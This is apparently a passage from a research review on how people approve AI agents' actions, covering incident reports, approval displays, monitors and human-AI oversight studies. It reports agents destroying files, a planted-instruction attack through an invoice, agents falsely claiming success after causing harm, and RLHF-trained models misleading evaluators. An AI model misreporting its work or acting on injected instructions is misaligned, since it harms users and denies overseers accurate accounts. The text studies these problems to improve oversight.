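A reviewer can read every prompt carefully and still approve a seriously harmful step. Suppose the manager sees a request to delete a file named "Budget (2).xlsx". She understands the words, and the name suggests a duplicate. But she also needs to know what the deletion will affect, for example whether another spreadsheet takes its figures from this file, and how it combines with the agent's earlier steps. If the agent overwrote the other copy of the budget five steps ago, this deletion would remove the last one, which is not what she meant when she told it to remove duplicates.

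A reviewer can understand the wording in the prompt and still be wrong about what the step will do. Its effects depend on what is in her files at that moment, and what it completes depends on everything the agent has already done.

### From a command to its effects

Sometimes even the wording of an approval prompt is hard to follow. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user asking Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched the file to confirm the result. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about that editing command, which can change any text in any file the user can edit. The longest command Codex wrote in the researchers' tests was 330 characters long.

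Short commands can reveal even less. One of the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involved the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation. It runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. Those instructions might install a library, delete the user's documents or send her passwords to a stranger, and the approval prompt would look the same in each case. To find out what the command will do, she would have to check the file, any other scripts it runs and any software it downloads. Her approval also covers whatever the file contains when the command runs, which may differ from what she read if the agent has edited it since.

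Agents rarely check what a command will do, as shown by tests on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In three projects, the harmful instructions were in a single readable script. In five, they were in scripts that other files called, and in three they were inside a compiled program with no source code to read. Without the staging filesystem, Claude Code let the damage happen in all three projects with a single readable script, which were the easiest to check.

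Codex stopped for approval in every project because its sandbox had blocked the command. Zhong and colleagues did not count this as a success, since the prompt showed the command but not its hidden effects, so they had no reason to assume that a user would refuse. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many users would have refused. But it does show why counting prompts is a poor measure of safety, since a prompt can appear at the right moment without giving the user the information needed to decide.

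Staging shows a reviewer the effects directly, but she still has to judge whether they are right. In one of the projects, an installation script replaced the user's settings with defaults meant for a live system. Claude saw the new settings and concluded that they were the normal result of an installation, but someone who knew why the old settings were there would have objected.

### What 290 public reports can show

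Unclear prompts have contributed to real damage. Zhong and colleagues classified 158 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. They labeled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports came from GitHub issue pages, where developers report software faults (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11).

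Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action; six involved both. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software contributed to 218. Many reports had several causes.

Of the 207 reports of actual or demonstrated harm, agents overwrote files in 44% and deleted them in 39%, and the other 17% involved leaked secrets. The 40% of losses that nobody could fully repair consist of 23% that were total and 17% that were partial. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, most of which involved stolen passwords or keys.

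These percentages are not rates of harm per session or per prompt, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. Someone who approves an obscure command that turns out to be harmless has nothing to report, and someone who refuses a harmful one probably won't write about it either. The collection therefore consists almost entirely of failures of human review.

Comparisons within the collection have the same weakness. The counts of 80 and 31 do not show that automatic approval is more dangerous than unclear prompts. If, to use invented numbers, the 80 reports came from eight million sessions with automatic approval and the 31 from one million sessions with prompts, the sessions with prompts would have produced about three times as many reports per session. Similarly, 97 reports concern Claude Code and 28 concern Copilot, but the difference could reflect how many people use each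 product or where they complain.

The count of 31 may also be too low even for these reports, because a user who misunderstood a prompt may not realize it and may describe only what the agent did. The reports are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often, and they show that people have approved commands whose effects they could not have known from the prompt.

### Permission screens on phones

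Research on phone permissions better measures how many people understand what they approve. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and users could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had installed an app on their own before, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten (42%) had never noticed that the screen listed any. Three of those who knew about the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped.

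The survey also tested comprehension by showing each respondent three permission warnings, chosen at random from 11, and asking them to select what each would allow an app to do. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions (3%) got them all right. On average, 21% of answers were completely correct, meaning that the respondent selected every correct option and no wrong one. But 53% of answers included at least one correct option, so many people partly understood a permission but thought it covered more or less than it did.

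Some of the mistakes came from the screen's design. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that it would let an app place calls, but 27 thought it would let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Even the label "Full Internet access" misled people. Only 41% of those asked knew that this permission would let an app send information to its maker's server.

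People who said they had looked at permissions got only 30% of their answers completely right, compared with 19% for the rest, so making everyone read the screen would have left most of the misunderstanding in place. The screens did give a minority of users some protection. About a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had decided against an app because of its permissions, and most respondents said they had done so at some time.

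These users had much less technical knowledge than most people who run coding agents. Their decision was also harder in one respect, because a permission covers everything an app might do with it while it is installed, whereas an approval prompt covers one action at a specific time. That difference mostly disappears when the action is to run a script. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" lets the script use her whole account for as long as it runs, which is closer to granting a phone permission than to approving a single deletion.

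### Harm that depends on earlier steps

Even a reviewer who knows exactly what an action will change may not know what series of steps it completes. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in one of the documents the agent reads, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

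A reviewer who checks each part of the request will find nothing wrong, because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request violates the user's instructions only because of how the agent made the attachment several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, such as an email to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

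Step approval is especially vulnerable to such violations because reviewers judge each action separately. In the example, the agent has a good reason to read the invoices, and saving some of the rows in a working file is harmless in itself, so a careful reviewer could reasonably approve both. Asking only about irreversible actions doesn't solve the problem either, because she would then see only the request to send the file, not the earlier steps that explain it.

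To find cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the content of each file came from. If the agent writes a new file *z* after reading files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

origins(*z*) ⊇ origins(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(*z*ₖ)

which means that the new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. The monitor can therefore trace report.csv back to the invoices, whatever the agent named it. An honest file of totals also comes from the invoices, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived the attachment as well as where the data started. It then compares the result with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses the last of these when the record is too incomplete to tell.

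The researchers tested the monitor on 120 scripted requests that broke the user's instructions and 120 that didn't. It flagged 107 of the violations (89%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also flagged five acceptable requests. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The requests were variations on 24 templates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 240 independent cases. Still, the drop from 69 to 16 suggests that a single request reveals little about this kind of violation, even when fatigue isn't a factor.

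### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues then tested how much a better display helps people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, making 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions were harmful, and some were the last in a sequence of up to 12 steps.

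The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second display added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth, the researchers' own Cumulative Consent Ledger, was a consequence display. It contained the same facts as the log but connected them to show what the action would lead to. In the invoice example, it quoted the user's instruction, highlighted the two earlier steps that produced the attachment, and stated above the buttons that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

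| Display | Harmful actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

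Volunteers with the short description approved 66 of 120 harmful actions, and those with the consequence display approved 29. Most of the reduction, 27 of the 37, came from giving people more facts. This is good evidence that conventional prompts leave out information that people need and can use.

The benefit of connecting the facts is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per display, a few unusually careful volunteers in one group could account for the difference. The gain in comprehension over the log was also uncertain, but the evidence that the consequence display saves time is somewhat stronger.

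The one-sentence explanation also showed no benefit when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful actions with either display, though 30 decisions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and they suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

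The median decision took twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description, and volunteers rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also rejected 14.2% of acceptable actions, compared with 8.3% with the short description. Some of the improvement in catching harmful actions may therefore come from volunteers being more suspicious of all actions, though approvals of harmful actions fell about five times as much as approvals of acceptable ones.

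None of these rates carries over to ordinary use, because half of the proposals in the study were harmful, and people who keep finding violations learn to look for them. Volunteers approved 73% of all actions with the short description and 55% with the consequence display, whereas Claude Code users approve 97%. If a reviewer rejected 14.2% of acceptable proposals in a workload where one in 1,000 was harmful, she would reject about 142 harmless actions for every harmful one she saw. Real users would probably become less suspicious long before rejecting that many, and would then catch a smaller share of the harmful actions. The sessions also lasted only about 20 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether people would still read a full log on their fiftieth prompt.

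Even if the rates did carry over, the consequence display would not be worth using for every action. Take the earlier example in which 1% of proposals are bad, each bad one wastes two hours, and each false rejection takes five minutes to sort out. Compared with the short description, the consequence display would prevent an average of 22 more seconds of loss per proposal, but it would take 17 more seconds to read and add another 17 seconds of sorting out false rejections. If each bad proposal instead destroyed a full day's work, the display would prevent 89 more seconds of loss for the same 34 seconds of extra time. It therefore makes sense to reserve the consequence display for actions that could do serious or permanent harm.

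### Are smaller steps easier to understand?

Defenders of step approval argue that a person can evaluate a small step more easily than a large one. Code review is a good test of this because changes vary widely in size.

The clearest support comes from an experiment in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). Fifty participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones to a text editor whose code they had never worked on. The researchers had added defects to all three changes. On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones.

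Some defects are easier to find than others, so the researchers also compared how often participants found a single type, in which a programmer passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Participants found the example in the small change 76% of the time. Those whose first large change contained similar defects found one of them 36% of the time.

Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were freshest. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap was about as wide for the first large review as for the second. The large changes were about ten times the size of the small one, but participants spent only about three times as long on them, so Baum and colleagues can't say whether the large changes overloaded people or people put less effort into each part.

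Other research mostly agrees. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites several studies that found reviews of larger changes less effective, and a developer who said he couldn't review a change well if it exceeded 50 lines. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security flaw when a change affected more directories. The number of directories was the most predictive of the nine factors that the study found distinguished reviews that caught a flaw from those that missed it.

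All of these results compare small jobs with large ones. Step approval instead cuts a single job into pieces, and the reviewer still has to judge all of them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment closer to this. In it, 28 developers and students reviewed the same 100 or so lines of changes to a small computer game, with three defects hidden in them. Half of the participants received everything as one change, and the other half received two separate changes, one that added a feature and one that reorganized existing code.

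| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Improvements suggested | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Separating the changes did not help people find more defects, finish sooner or understand the purpose of the changes better. However, with 14 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Screen recordings showed that people who received separate changes more often opened related files to see how the new code fitted in. Di Biase and colleagues think this explains why they raised fewer false alarms.

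The same recordings suggest that when a piece is too small, the reviewer has to look outside it for information she needs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers asked about the context a change would fit into. It also cites a study that strongly linked defects found after release to the share of reviewers who lacked expertise in that part of the program. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers were more likely to notice a security flaw in a file they had reviewed before, while general reviewing experience made no difference.

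Baum and colleagues studied defects that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from several parts of the code. Participants found these about as often as other defects in one of the large changes, but in the other they found 21% of them, compared with 35% of all defects. People who could hold more information in working memory tended to find more of these defects but did no better with others. Spotting a cumulative violation also requires combining information, but the reviewer has more to remember because the relevant facts may have appeared in different prompts an hour apart. Splitting a task into steps can therefore force the reviewer to piece together from memory a problem that would otherwise be visible in one place.

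*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study of 330,343 proposed changes from 182 software projects, suggests that changes can be too small as well as too large. When developers modified a file again in the next change, the new modification fixed a bug more than 60% of the time if the original change had covered two or three files, 35% if it had covered ten, and more than 59% if it had covered more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while large ones divide their attention among too many files. The odds that any one file would receive a comment fell by about 9% with each additional file in the change.

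That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The overall association between size and later bug fixes was weak, and small changes may differ from larger ones in ways unrelated to review. For example, developers may make many small changes to the parts of a program that keep breaking. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as an ideal size and recommend dividing work so that each piece makes sense on its own.

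Agents' steps seldom meet that standard, because the tools determine where one action ends and the next begins. If an agent sends thirty deletion prompts, each is short, but a reviewer can't tell from any one of them that the agent is deleting every file with comments in it. The changes in these studies were also much larger than most agent actions. Even in the two-part version in the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, each part had a recognizable purpose. The research therefore supports keeping each review short and coherent, but not assuming that people understand a task better the more finely it is divided.

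### Recorded events and the agent's own account

If a prompt has to include more about what happened earlier, the designer must decide where that information comes from. An agent can easily write a plain-language summary, which may include its reasons for wanting to do something, and a log of file operations doesn't show those. But if the agent has misunderstood what it did, its summary will contain the same mistake.

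Zhong and colleagues recorded how agents reacted after causing harm. Where the reports made this clear, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologized, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results or a claim to have fixed bugs that were still there. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. The sample includes only failures that someone made public, so it doesn't show how accurate agents' summaries usually are. But reviewers most need an accurate account when something has gone wrong, and in these cases the agent would seldom have given them one. Training agents on reviewers' approvals could make their accounts even less reliable, because it would also reward explanations that only look good to the reviewer.

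For these reasons, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built never reads the agent's account of its actions. A separate recorder captures each request the agent makes to a tool, along with the request's exact details and observed effects. The display takes the file and recipient from this record and links its statement about the consequences to the events that support it, so the reviewer can check them. If the details of an action change after she approves it, the design requires another check.

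The monitor depends on recorded events, and when the researchers removed part of the record, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64%. Treating every "unknown" as a reason to block then reduced the share of harmless tasks one agent completed from 83% to 77%. A monitor can also be wrong without signalling any uncertainty, and a reviewer who trusts its short statement may not open the evidence behind it. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study didn't test this. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure how often they notice.

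A complete record also can't supply instructions that the user never gave. When the researchers stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's instructions, it caught only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and false alarms rose from five in 120 to 15 in 120. The manager told her agent to remove duplicates but didn't mention her colleague's comments. A record could show her that only the older spreadsheet contains comments, but she would still have to recognize that they matter.

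## What experiments show about people judging AI work

The manager must tell good AI work from work that only looks good, whether she is reviewing a deletion that looks like sensible tidying or a report that reads well. Researchers have tested this ability mostly on finished answers, code and plans, because they can establish beforehand which ones are right. Few of these experiments involve approving an action, but they are relevant to step approval because it depends on the same ability.

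### Checking what a computer-use agent did

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three live tasks and missed many errors. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

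The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart in the browser held only two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements for the answer together with a list of the agent's assumptions.

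| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference, so the participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had been reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process, and participants who saw it did worst on wrong answers. The checklist left out the process, but that didn't solve the problem, because people felt lost without it and opened the full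 trace more often.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new display. The typical spread of individual times was about 62 seconds, so *g* is about −0.65, negative because the time fell.

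| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A study of 12 people can establish little. The interval for time saved includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 with the other. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgments concerned right answers. They also imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help this sample catch more errors.

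Only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. One likely cause is that the checklist was based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

Asking reviewers questions may work better than asking them for check marks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan and draft. People who got questions about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who got what-if questions missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was modest, and no other pair of groups differed reliably.

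### When training rewards approval

Training a model on people's approval may make its work harder to review. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing how well people judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to earn high scores from a program that stands in for human raters.

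In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes, enough for an average reader to read about a fifth of the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their work. In the reading task, which used two versions of the training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first version and from 47% to 70% with the second. In the programming task, that share rose by 18 points. After the first version of the reading training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

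In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. The code had cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The scoring program wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and repeated one version of the reading training with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also see only part of the evidence, but their paper hadn't mentioned this.

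Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, which still show that people with a few minutes per item can get much worse at judging a model's work when the work has hardly improved. But the evaluations are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, since a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound convincing. The models were also small and dated from 2023. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible.

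### Code that passes its tests

Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing automatic tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 of how open-source maintainers judge AI agents' code. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed agents' solutions to problems from a standard programming benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

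That doesn't mean half of the code was harmful, since maintainers also refuse changes that work but are badly written. The agents had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as a human contributor would. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, a test checks only what its author thought to check, so a reviewer who approves a change because the tests passed may miss faults that someone who knows the project would find.

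### Giving reviewers criticism or evidence

One way to help reviewers is to have a second model look for faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to critique code. To create training examples, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

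Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, because they deleted some of its comments. But they seldom added comments of their own, and the combination caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the contractors improved on CriticGPT mainly by reducing false alarms.

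Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied what a reviewer should see. The Google DeepMind team built a model that searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But the model's confidence was low for 280 sentences, and on those the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the human vote for these sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose a confidence cutoff that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

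The researchers then showed raters different parts of the model's output and measured their accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. When the model's verdict was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86%, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so this help didn't raise accuracy overall. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved less when the model was right, reaching 79%, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Replacing the unaided raters' votes with theirs raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

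The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences when working unaided, and the evidence no longer helped raters on the doubtful ones. Showing the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made raters do worse. A company that tests a display on beginners may therefore misjudge how its experienced reviewers will use it.

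Showing people an AI's verdict can work well when they can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt cases in which the defendant had never responded. For each of seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment, a randomly chosen half of the students saw an AI recommendation with quotes from the case files. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the other students and took 26% less time per requirement.

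Students with the AI's help caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. Part of the aided students' advantage may come from a rule that counted unfinished answers as "satisfied" after ten minutes, which would hurt slower reviewers more. The AI was also right about 93% of the time, whereas DeepMind's model was right on only 60% of the doubtful sentences. A reviewer who defers to an AI that is nearly always right will usually do better, even if she seldom notices its mistakes.

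### Why people and AI together often fall short

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Help from AI usually improved people's performance, but often not enough to match the AI. Some later papers wrongly imply that the combination did worse than people alone. Combinations did best where people alone had been better than the AI.

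The relevant comparison depends on what a company would do otherwise. If a person would judge the work alone, adding the AI improves decisions on average. But where an automatic check already outperforms the person, adding human review may make decisions worse unless the reviewer contributes something the check lacks.

The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Two large studies in 2026 tested newer models on many kinds of task. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the 952 test questions right. Using human answers wherever the model's confidence seemed lower raised this to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions.

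People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

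Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks closer to the work of overseeing AI, including judging whether an agent's plan was safe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and used the majority answer of three people for each item. Unaided people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The people and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. None of the methods they tried came close. Even with the best rule for each combination of task and method, choosing between human and AI answers did slightly worse on average than relying on the better of the two.

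Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like its own. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but it rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right by itself and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another option on the list was right, people rarely picked the right one. They did so 11% of the time in one of the eight sets of questions and 16% in another.

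The results for agents' plans are the most relevant to step approval. Without help, people correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% when they had the three suggestions, and to 84.9% when a Gemini model instead divided the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. But people got better at recognizing safe plans. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change.

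### Letting two models argue

A single AI adviser argues for one answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's errors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both arrangements with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which the researchers assigned to the wrong side about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

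When people began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still gave the right answer at the end. An agent that explains why its action should go ahead is also a single adviser, although most of the actions agents propose are acceptable.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics. About half of the participants were recruited because they began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a session with one adviser. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the percentages imply that 53 of the 92 people who judged a debate ended with the right answer, which is not reliably better than guessing between two answers.

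Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. Debate improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. Earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues found that debate helps human and AI judges when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, but not consistently otherwise. The DeepMind team also tried a one-round debate on its doubtful sentences, which neither helped people nor led them to rely too much on the AI.

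Debate also takes too long for ordinary approvals. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, so an agent that made 60 requests an hour would need 11 hours of debate for each hour it ran. Debate could be practical for a few serious decisions, such as whether to delete a live database.

### From finished work to single actions

The finding most likely to apply to step-by-step approval is that an AI's recommendation makes people more willing to accept both its good work and its bad work. Suppose that 3% of an agent's proposals are bad and that AI recommendations change a reviewer's judgments as much as Sonnet's three suggestions did. In 10,000 proposals, the reviewer would correctly approve about 708 more good ones and wrongly approve about 48 more bad ones. Overall accuracy would rise by 6.6 percentage points, but the recommendations would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval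 did less harm than about 15 wrong rejections. Wrongly approving an action that destroys data usually does far more harm than that. Designers should therefore separately measure the share of bad proposals that reviewers reject, because it can fall while average accuracy rises.

Evidence is probably also more useful than a verdict when people approve actions. If a prompt shows which comments a deletion would destroy, the manager can check them, whereas if it says only that the file is a duplicate, she has to trust the agent. The experiment with 960 approval decisions is consistent with this, since people approved fewer harmful actions when they saw more of the facts.

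The exact error rates don't apply to people approving an agent's actions. In most of these experiments, a third or more of the AI's answers were wrong, and people had minutes to judge each one. Someone approving an agent's actions spends seconds on each and rarely sees a bad one, so she would probably miss a larger share of them. But a single deletion is simpler than a calculation of aquarium prices, and a careful person may understand it completely.

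Reviewers who approve actions also have to judge them before they happen. Someone who checks a finished order can look in the cart, and many participants in the third Microsoft study redid the task themselves. A reviewer can't try out a deletion before approving it unless the software stages the change. Evidence that people can check a finished answer is therefore weak evidence that they can predict an action's effects, even if checking work is generally easier than producing it.

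Finally, most of these experiments had an answer key, while many approvals depend on what the user wants. One participant in the first Microsoft study accepted five of the six tuna recipes as good enough, and others changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. The manager knows best how she wants her folder organized, which gives her an advantage over a paid rater. That advantage doesn't extend to facts she hasn't seen, such as the contents of a colleague's spreadsheet that the agent has read.

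## What a reviewer cannot see when the AI knows more

If an agent has read a colleague's spreadsheet and the manager hasn't, she can open the file before she answers, but she can't look up a pattern that an AI has learned from millions of examples and nobody has written down. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that sends a person its camera pictures and laser-scanner readings. The person has the same data as the drone but can't interpret the scanner readings, so the drone may judge an obstacle's shape and distance much better than she can. If it asks permission to fly forward, she has little basis for an answer, however carefully she studies the screen.

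### Informed oversight

Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. An overseer can reliably reward good actions only if it can learn what the agent knows about how good each action is. "Knows" means only that the agent's predictions or choices depend on the information.

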